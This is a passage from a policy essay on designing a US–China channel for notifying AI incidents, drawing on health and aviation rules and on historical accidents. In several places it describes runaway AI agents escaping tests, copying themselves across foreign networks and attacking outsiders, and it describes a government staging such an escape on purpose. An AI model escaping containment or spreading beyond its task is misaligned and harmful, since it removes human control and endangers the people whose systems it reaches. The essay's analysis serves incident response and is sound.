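However, the hotline record is a warning for Brookings too. Chinese staff answered the Americans' test calls for years but failed to put through difficult calls. A technical exchange could likewise run smoothly until the first time someone has bad news to report. The same evidence weakens Elmgren and Koh's hope that routine use will keep their channel ready for an emergency. A useful drill would include an awkward message, such as a report that an American AI agent has entered a Chinese ministry's network, and require an answer from someone with the authority to act.

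The two governments could narrow the dispute by sorting messages by purpose, as in the 2013 design. This would let them keep accusations away from the engineers while still acknowledging that state attacks happen.

| Purpose of the message | Suitable line between the United States and China | Condition of that line in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Help stop an attack, without naming a culprit | AI incident channel, or the emergency teams | The governments have agreed to set up the channel, but have not shown that it works |
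| Ask about an attack, or accuse the other state | Foreign ministries | Ordinary diplomacy; the cybercrime hotline of 2015 has lapsed |
| Prevent a clash between the two militaries | Defense Telephone Link | It exists, and a new memorandum is under negotiation |
| Manage a crisis that could lead to war | Leaders' hotline | It exists, but calls went unanswered in 1999 and 2001 |

The second line is the most obvious gap. A link with China like the Nuclear Risk Reduction Center's, staffed around the clock, would let American officials send a formal question about an AI attack and let Chinese officials ask about American attacks. Judging by 2016, the first reply would be a denial. The question would still be worth sending, because the law on countermeasures normally requires a victim to call on the other state to stop before retaliating, and a dated message would prove that the victim had done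 so.

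## Incidents whose origin is unknown or disputed

Officials can choose the right line only if they know whether an AI incident is an accident, a crime or another state's attack, and in the first hours they often cannot tell. Even the FBI's unusually fast attribution of the Binance theft of October 2026 took about two days. In that time, eight copies of a runaway agent would become 2,048 if their number doubled every six hours. A warning is most useful within hours, while attribution may take weeks or months. If a channel admits only non-state incidents, its officials therefore cannot know what to admit.

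Elmgren and Koh's rule would keep ambiguous incidents on the channel, but a cautious official could still read it as a reason to wait. If American officials wait and the incident turns out to be an accident, Chinese hospitals lose hours they could have used to protect themselves. If the officials warn China and a Chinese security service caused the incident, they have told the attackers what the victims know.

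Attribution is also a poor test when time is short. Gomez and Machado found that thresholds closely tied to legal definitions may be impractical under time pressure, and suggested replacing them with measurable ones set in advance. A duty officer would find it very hard to judge whether a hacking group is legally acting for a state, but much easier to check whether an agent is still spreading and whether it has reached another country.

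### How an accident can pass for an attack

Christopher LaRoche argued in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that the United States and China have not agreed which incidents call for a warning or how to respond to one. According to EconoTimes, he concluded that one side could therefore misread a technical event as an attack. An American AI agent that reads files in a Chinese ministry leaves much the same traces whether it escaped from a test or a spy sent it. If the United States sends no message, Chinese officials have to guess which happened, and they may interpret the silence as hostile.

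In September 2026, American and Chinese security experts warned that an AI system could interfere with a nuclear command network or launch a military cyber operation, leaving a government minutes to decide whether the other country had attacked. AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) adds that the experts belong to a dialogue whose work helps inform official talks. No investigation could establish responsibility that quickly, but the other government could have time to send a message acknowledging that the system was its own and that nobody had ordered the action.

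Some people close to AI policy doubt that a government would be so hasty. One, whom NonZero does not name, wrote that if the power grid failed and the culprit could be China or a rogue AI, "we wouldn't jump to a conclusion." NonZero replied that leaders face domestic pressures that foreigners tend to underestimate. Americans may assume, for example, that Xi Jinping can ignore public anger, when he may sometimes feel he has to indulge it. Wilkinson recommends working out in advance how officials and technical experts would explain an AI crisis to the public without encouraging panic or mistaken blame.

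Lonergan (2026) argues in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* that the September agreement is a confidence-building measure rather than arms control, because it restrains neither side's AI development and has no means of verification or enforcement. Confidence-building measures are voluntary steps that make rivals less opaque to each other and so lower the risk of accidental escalation. If she is right, the channel has to cover incidents of unknown origin, because they are the easiest to misread.

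### Disease outbreaks

Health officials have the same problem with outbreaks, which may come from an animal, a laboratory accident or a weapon. The International Health Regulations, which bind 196 countries according to WHO, do not make countries find out which before they report. The current text is in WHO's *Notification to States Parties of amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024). These are the articles that matter most for an incident of unknown origin:

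- **Article 6:** A country must notify WHO within 24 hours of assessing that an event on its territory may be an international emergency. It then keeps sending what it learns, including the source of the risk where possible.
- **Article 7:** If a country has evidence of an unexpected or unusual event that may be such an emergency, it must share all relevant public health information "irrespective of origin or source".
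- **Article 8:** If a country knows too little to complete the assessment, it should keep WHO informed anyway. Until the 2024 amendments, this was only something it "may" do.
- **Article 10:** If WHO hears of an outbreak from someone else and asks about it, the country must reply or at least acknowledge the request within 24 hours.
- **Article 11:** WHO generally keeps a country's report from other governments until certain conditions apply, such as confirmed international spread.

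Countries may therefore discuss where an outbreak came from, but they do not have to know the origin before they send a warning. The regulations also exclude law enforcement and security measures from their definition of health measures.

Since the late 1980s, any UN member state has been able to ask the Secretary-General to investigate the alleged use of chemical or biological weapons. The Secretary-General can send experts to take samples and interview witnesses. In 2013 such a team went to Syria and confirmed that someone had fired rockets containing the nerve agent sarin at Ghouta, a suburban area near Damascus. Although the procedure exists to handle accusations, the team's mandate was to establish whether anyone had used chemical weapons, not who had. Doctors treating the victims of a suspected biological attack could keep sending case numbers to WHO throughout such an investigation.

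The COVID-19 pandemic shows the value and limits of this approach. Governments and scientists still disagree about whether the virus came from an animal or a laboratory, so a system that required an answer before issuing a warning would not have issued one yet. But governments can still fear blame even when the notification form doesn't ask about it. WHO first learned of the cases on 31 December 2019 from a public notice by Wuhan's health commission. It asked the Chinese government for information on 1 January and received it on 3 January, later than Article 10 allows.

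During negotiations on the 2024 amendments to the International Health Regulations, Malaysia proposed that WHO should not pass notified information to anyone engaged directly or indirectly in conflict or violence (WHO, 2023). The adopted Article 6 contains no such ban. The ban would have required WHO to judge each recipient before passing on a warning, and a rule against notifying state attackers creates the same difficulty for AI incidents.

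The health timetable is also too slow to copy. According to WHO's *Reporting events*, countries should assess an event within 48 hours and then have another 24 to notify. That may be acceptable for a virus that takes days to make someone ill, but a runaway agent could double 12 times in those three days.

### Aircraft accidents

Aviation has a more detailed rule for cases where an apparent accident starts to look deliberate. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, sets standards for investigating crashes in *Annex 13* (2024) to the treaty that governs civil aviation. Under the annex, the only aim of an investigation is to prevent further accidents, not to assign blame or liability (paragraph 3.1). The country where a crash happens must notify the others concerned, such as those that registered and built the aircraft. It must send whatever information it has without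 waiting for missing details (4.2).

If investigators know or suspect "unlawful interference", such as sabotage or a hijacking, the investigator in charge must immediately arrange for the aviation security authorities to be informed (5.11). According to ICAO's training material, investigators need not be certain, and the interference need not have caused the crash. In a practice exercise set in an invented country, investigators have at most three hours to assess the suspicion, get approval and send the letter.

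According to an ICAO manual quoted in the same training material, safety investigators should continue their work alongside any judicial inquiry and complete their report. Annex 13 keeps their work separate from proceedings about blame (5.4.1). It also limits the use of cockpit recordings and witness statements for other purposes (5.12), so that people will keep speaking frankly to investigators. Countries with a right to take part can examine the wreckage and see all the relevant evidence (5.25).

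The investigation of Malaysia Airlines flight 17 shows that investigators can give airlines safety lessons before a court decides who was guilty. A missile destroyed the aircraft over eastern Ukraine in July 2014 and killed all 298 people on board. Ukraine, which was fighting Russian-backed forces there, handed the safety investigation to the Netherlands, the home of most of the victims. In October 2015 the Dutch Safety Board concluded that a Buk missile had brought the aircraft down and criticised Ukraine for not closing the airspace. It did not say who had fired the missile. A separate international criminal investigation pursued that question, and a Dutch court convicted three men in November 2022, seven years after the safety report.

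Security inquiries often impede safety inquiries. The law firm DAC Beachcroft found that parallel criminal or judicial proceedings are the most common reason for late or missing accident reports. Some countries suspend the safety investigation or restrict its access to evidence. Cases involving suspected hostile acts or national security are less likely than others to lead to a full public report.

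An investigating government may also be a suspect. On 8 January 2020, Iranian forces shot down a Ukrainian airliner near Tehran and killed 176 people. Iran blamed a technical fault for three days before admitting that its air defences had mistaken the aircraft for a missile. Iran then led the safety investigation. According to a working paper submitted to ICAO, Annex 13 does not fully address cases where a state was itself involved in bringing down an aircraft.

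In March 2026, ICAO adopted changes that address part of this problem. A government with a real or apparent conflict of interest may hand the investigation to another country or a regional body, invite ICAO or third countries to observe, and publish verified facts early. ATCNews' *ICAO strengthens global framework for accident investigations, addresses conflicts of interest* (2026) reports that the changes apply from 23 November 2028. These measures are optional, so the governments with the most to hide can decline them.

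Two governments setting up an AI channel could copy aviation's instruction to tell security officials immediately if an attack is suspected. They should also agree in writing that the technical exchange will continue after that, because aviation investigators have often argued for this and lost.

### When to warn a possible attacker

Continuing to share information with a government that may be the attacker carries a risk. A simple calculation shows how much suspicion the sender should tolerate. Let *p* be the probability that the recipient is behind the incident. If the recipient is innocent, the warning is worth *B*, because the recipient can help contain the damage. If the recipient is the attacker, the warning costs *E*, because the attacker learns what the victim has found and can destroy evidence or change methods. On average, the warning is worth

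(1 − *p*) × *B* − *p* × *E*.

This is positive when *p* is below *B* / (*B* + *E*), so the sender should notify in that case. The numbers in the table are illustrations, not estimates.

| Message | *B* | *E* | Notify while the probability of guilt is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full technical message | 4 | 10 | 29% |
| Protective steps and containment requests only | 3 | 1 | 75% |
| Full technical message, sent six hours late | 2 | 10 | 17% |

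The second row matters most for designing a channel. If the sender leaves out everything about how it found the intruder, the message is slightly less useful to an innocent recipient but reveals much less to a guilty one. When the recipient is 50% likely to be guilty, the sender should withhold the full message but send this protective version. Officials therefore gain more from deciding what to include than from trying to establish who is guilty before they write.

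The third row assumes that the value of a warning halves every six hours while the harm from warning an attacker stays the same. If American officials think there is a 20% chance that China is responsible, they should send China the full message at once, but six hours later a 20% chance is too high to justify sending it. Waiting makes sense only if investigators can lower that probability faster than the warning loses its value, which they rarely can on the first night.

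The formula does not account for the possible benefit of warning even a guilty government whose weapon has spread further than it intended. NotPetya, for example, also hit companies in Russia, the country accused of releasing it. The formula also depends on officials stating *p* honestly. An intelligence agency that dislikes sharing could always suggest a higher number, so the decision should not rest with that agency alone.

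### A hand-off rule

The precedents and the calculation suggest a rule in which suspicion changes the contents of the messages but does not stop them.

| | Nobody knows who is responsible | Investigators suspect the recipient | The sender's government concludes that the recipient did it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The duty officer, who sends the first notice without asking about blame | The duty officer, who tells the security authorities at once and limits the messages | A named senior official outside the channel, on written advice and with high confidence |
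| What continues | The full standard message, acknowledgements and updates | Protective steps, containment status, and requests to disconnect servers | Warnings needed to protect life, and notice when the danger is over |
| What stops | Nothing beyond the usual exclusions, such as weights and attack code | Logs, forensic findings, and anything that shows how investigators found the intruder | All other technical exchange about this incident |
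| Where questions of blame go | Nowhere yet | The sender's own investigators | The foreign ministries, or a leaders' line in a crisis |

A senior official, such as a deputy national security adviser, should make the final decision after hearing from the channel's engineers and diplomats and from intelligence agencies and prosecutors. That official can weigh the risk to an investigation against the risk to people abroad. If the engineers and diplomats decided, they would become the attribution body that Elmgren and Koh wanted to keep out of the channel, and their counterparts would treat every call as a possible interrogation. Intelligence agencies and prosecutors should only advise, because they have their own reasons to prefer silence.

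If that official makes no decision, the protective messages should continue. Otherwise anyone could close the channel by asking for another day of analysis. The two governments could agree to a review every 12 hours while an agent is still spreading. They could also agree that each decides only about its own messages. If Washington moved its accusation to the foreign ministries, Chinese officials could still use the channel to report that they had disconnected three servers, even if the two sides disagreed about the cause.

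In the example of the American agent that copied itself to Chinese servers, the duty officer in Washington sends Beijing the list of servers during the night and gives the cause as unknown. By morning, engineers have found signs of an intruder, and some suspect a Chinese security service. The officer informs the FBI within the hour and stops sending logs to Beijing, but still asks Beijing to take the servers offline. If the FBI concludes with high confidence two weeks later that the security service was responsible, the senior official closes the technical exchange and the State Department sends a formal question. If another copy appears in a Chinese hospital that afternoon, the duty officer still warns Beijing, because the patients had no part in the attack.

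Under this rule, a guilty Chinese service will guess that investigators have found something if American messages suddenly become vague. The sender can reduce this risk by keeping its first messages fairly short on detail in every case and sending updates at fixed times whether or not there is news, though innocent recipients would then get less information than they could use. The sender may leave things out, but it should never write that it has no suspicions when it does, because a single exposed lie would make recipients doubt later messages about real accidents.

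The rule should also return a case to the channel, under its old reference number and with a correction, if investigators clear the security service. Annex 13 similarly requires a state to reopen a closed investigation when significant new evidence appears (5.13). Cases that point to a third country need no hand-off, since sharing the evidence with Beijing does not tip off a culprit in Pyongyang unless Beijing passes it on.

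### When a government says it was an accident

A government that receives a notification must judge whether the sender is honest, because a government could attack another country and then report a malfunction. If an intelligence service falsely described an attack as a testing accident, the claim would be more plausible now that AI agents have attacked outsiders during tests, including tests by Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body.

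States have disguised attacks before. NotPetya displayed a ransom demand, but victims who paid could not recover their files, which suggested that the attackers wanted to destroy data and had made the worm look like the work of criminals. Russia denied responsibility and pointed out that its own companies had suffered.

How much a claim of accident should reassure the victim depends on who else would make it. Suppose the victim thinks there is a 30% chance that the other government attacked deliberately. If it did not, there is an 80% chance that it would send an accident notice. If it did, there is a 20% chance that it would send one anyway. After receiving a notice, the victim should put the probability of guilt at

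(0.3 × 0.2) / (0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.8) = 0.06 / 0.62, or about 10%.

If guilty governments send notices as often as innocent ones, a notice carries no information and suspicion stays at 30%. The table also shows how suspicious the victim should be if no notice comes. Its figures are again invented.

| Innocent governments that send a notice | Guilty governments that send one | Suspicion after a notice | Suspicion after silence |
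|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | 10% | 63% |
| 80% | 80% | 30% | 30% |
| 30% | 20% | 22% | 33% |

The first row is unstable because silence raises suspicion to 63%, which gives a guilty government a strong reason to send a notice too. As more guilty governments do so, the notices become worthless. A channel can therefore stay informative only if a false notice carries a penalty for the sender that a true one does not.

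The third row may best describe the present. An innocent government often sends nothing because it does not know about the incident, as in the weeks before OpenAI discovered the Medicare intrusion. As long as laboratories miss their own incidents this often, a notice is only weak evidence that a government is innocent, and its silence is hardly evidence of guilt. Both would be easier to interpret if companies monitored better for incidents and had to report them to their own government.

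Claims about incidents involving military AI may be the hardest to judge. In September 2026, CNN's sources said that American forces had nearly attacked a Chinese ship they believed was carrying parts for nuclear weapons, and that an AI error was involved (Campbell, 2026, *AI almost led the US military to start a war with China*). If the attack had gone ahead, people would have ordered it, and Beijing would have had to decide whether to believe that an AI error had misled them. Most of the evidence would have been in classified American systems.

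### What makes a false claim costly

Early notice is the simplest test of whether an incident was a state attack. It is good evidence against planned sabotage but weaker evidence against espionage. A government that reports a runaway agent before the victim has noticed it gives up surprise and helps the victim defend itself, which would ruin an attack that needs weeks inside a power grid. But a government that has already copied a ministry's files loses little by reporting an accident afterwards.

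Shared logs can expose a story that someone invented later. The sender could include a digital fingerprint of its logs in the first message and hand over the logs once it has removed any secrets. If it changed a single entry after the first message, the fingerprint would no longer match. Removing secrets also changes the logs, so the sender must either fingerprint the redacted version or fingerprint each part separately, which lets it withhold some parts and still prove that the others are original.

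The fingerprint proves only that the logs have not changed since the first message, so an attacker could prepare false logs in advance. The victim should compare the logs with records the sender does not control, such as those from hosting companies, payment services and the victim's own servers, because it is much harder to forge logs that agree with all of these. Matching records from two companies helped solve the Hugging Face case.

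Even genuine logs may not reveal intent. A government could give an agent a harmless task in a badly secured test environment, expecting it to break out towards a useful target, and the logs would show a real escape. The victim's best defence is probably to keep a count of which targets each country's accidents reach, because a country whose accidents repeatedly reach foreign defence ministries and never ordinary businesses gives grounds for suspicion.

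The notifying government can also help end the incident by cancelling the agent's accounts, providing the commands that stop the agent and paying for the damage. A saboteur who did this would give up most of what it hoped to gain from the attack, while an innocent government would lose only money and some pride, provided that both sides have agreed that such help is not an admission of legal fault.

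Independent inspection would provide the most convincing evidence but is the hardest to arrange. In 1979, anthrax killed more than 60 people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, while American officials suspected a leak from a military laboratory. After the Soviet Union collapsed, a team of American and Russian scientists found that most victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory, and that animals had died further along the same line. Their findings, published in 1994, refuted the Soviet explanation. Outsiders were not allowed to gather this evidence for more than a decade, by which time it was too late to calm a crisis.

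Asialink's *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* points out that inspectors can count missiles and warheads but would struggle to count algorithms, let alone discover everything each can do. Wilkinson reports that China cannot accept outside access to confidential model weights and training processes. American developers would also be unlikely to welcome Chinese inspectors.

An inspection after an incident could be narrower. To check whether an agent escaped from a test, inspectors need the test instructions, the network records and access to the staff who were on duty, but they may not need the model's weights. Experts from a third country whom both sides trust could examine this evidence on the developer's premises and report only whether it fits the claim, much like the observers that ICAO now suggests for sensitive crashes. Military systems would probably remain closed to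 them, so inspection would help most with civilian laboratories, whose claims of an accident are also the easiest to believe.

Washington and Beijing have announced none of these measures. Because the channel has no means of verification, a government can't use it to prove its claim that an incident was an accident. The review meetings that Godek and Elmgren propose would be a good place to examine the logs afterwards, and a government that expected this would have more reason to tell the truth when it first reported the incident.

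### Do claims of accident prevent retaliation?

Experiments and war games that directly test how a government's message after an AI incident affects retaliation are hard to find. Researchers could run one fairly easily. They could present officials with the same incident and either no message, an unsupported claim that it was an accident, or a claim backed by early notice and logs, then compare how many would retaliate. Until they do, the best evidence comes from a few military incidents.

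In May 1987 an Iraqi aircraft hit the American frigate USS Stark with two missiles and killed 37 sailors. Iraq quickly apologised and said that the pilot had mistaken the ship for an Iranian one. The United States accepted this explanation and did not retaliate, although Iraq never let American investigators question the pilot. The explanation was easier to accept because the United States favoured Iraq in the war with Iran.

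The United States had much less success explaining its bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999. It apologised, blamed outdated maps, sent a senior diplomat to Beijing with a detailed account and later paid compensation. China rejected the account as unconvincing and suspended military contacts, but did not respond with force. The United States offered more evidence than Iraq had but was less persuasive, so relations between the governments involved seem to have mattered more than the quality of the explanation.

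The closest parallel to a runaway AI agent is probably the cruise missile that India accidentally fired into Pakistan on 9 March 2022. It was unarmed and killed nobody. India did not explain the launch over the two countries' military hotline, and acknowledged it only on 11 March, a day after Pakistan announced it. India first blamed a technical malfunction, then in August dismissed three air force officers for departing from procedure. Pakistan did not retaliate, but it demanded a joint investigation, which India refused.

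In all three cases the victim held back, and in two of them it did so without believing or being able to check the whole story. The cases suggest that a claim of accident can give a government that already wants to avoid a fight a respectable reason not to start one. They do not prove that such a claim prevents retaliation, since Pakistan had already held back for two days before India explained anything. Pakistan could also see that a single missile had landed and no others were following. Officials watching an AI agent copy itself through their hospital networks would have no such reassurance unless the government it came from told them how to stop it.
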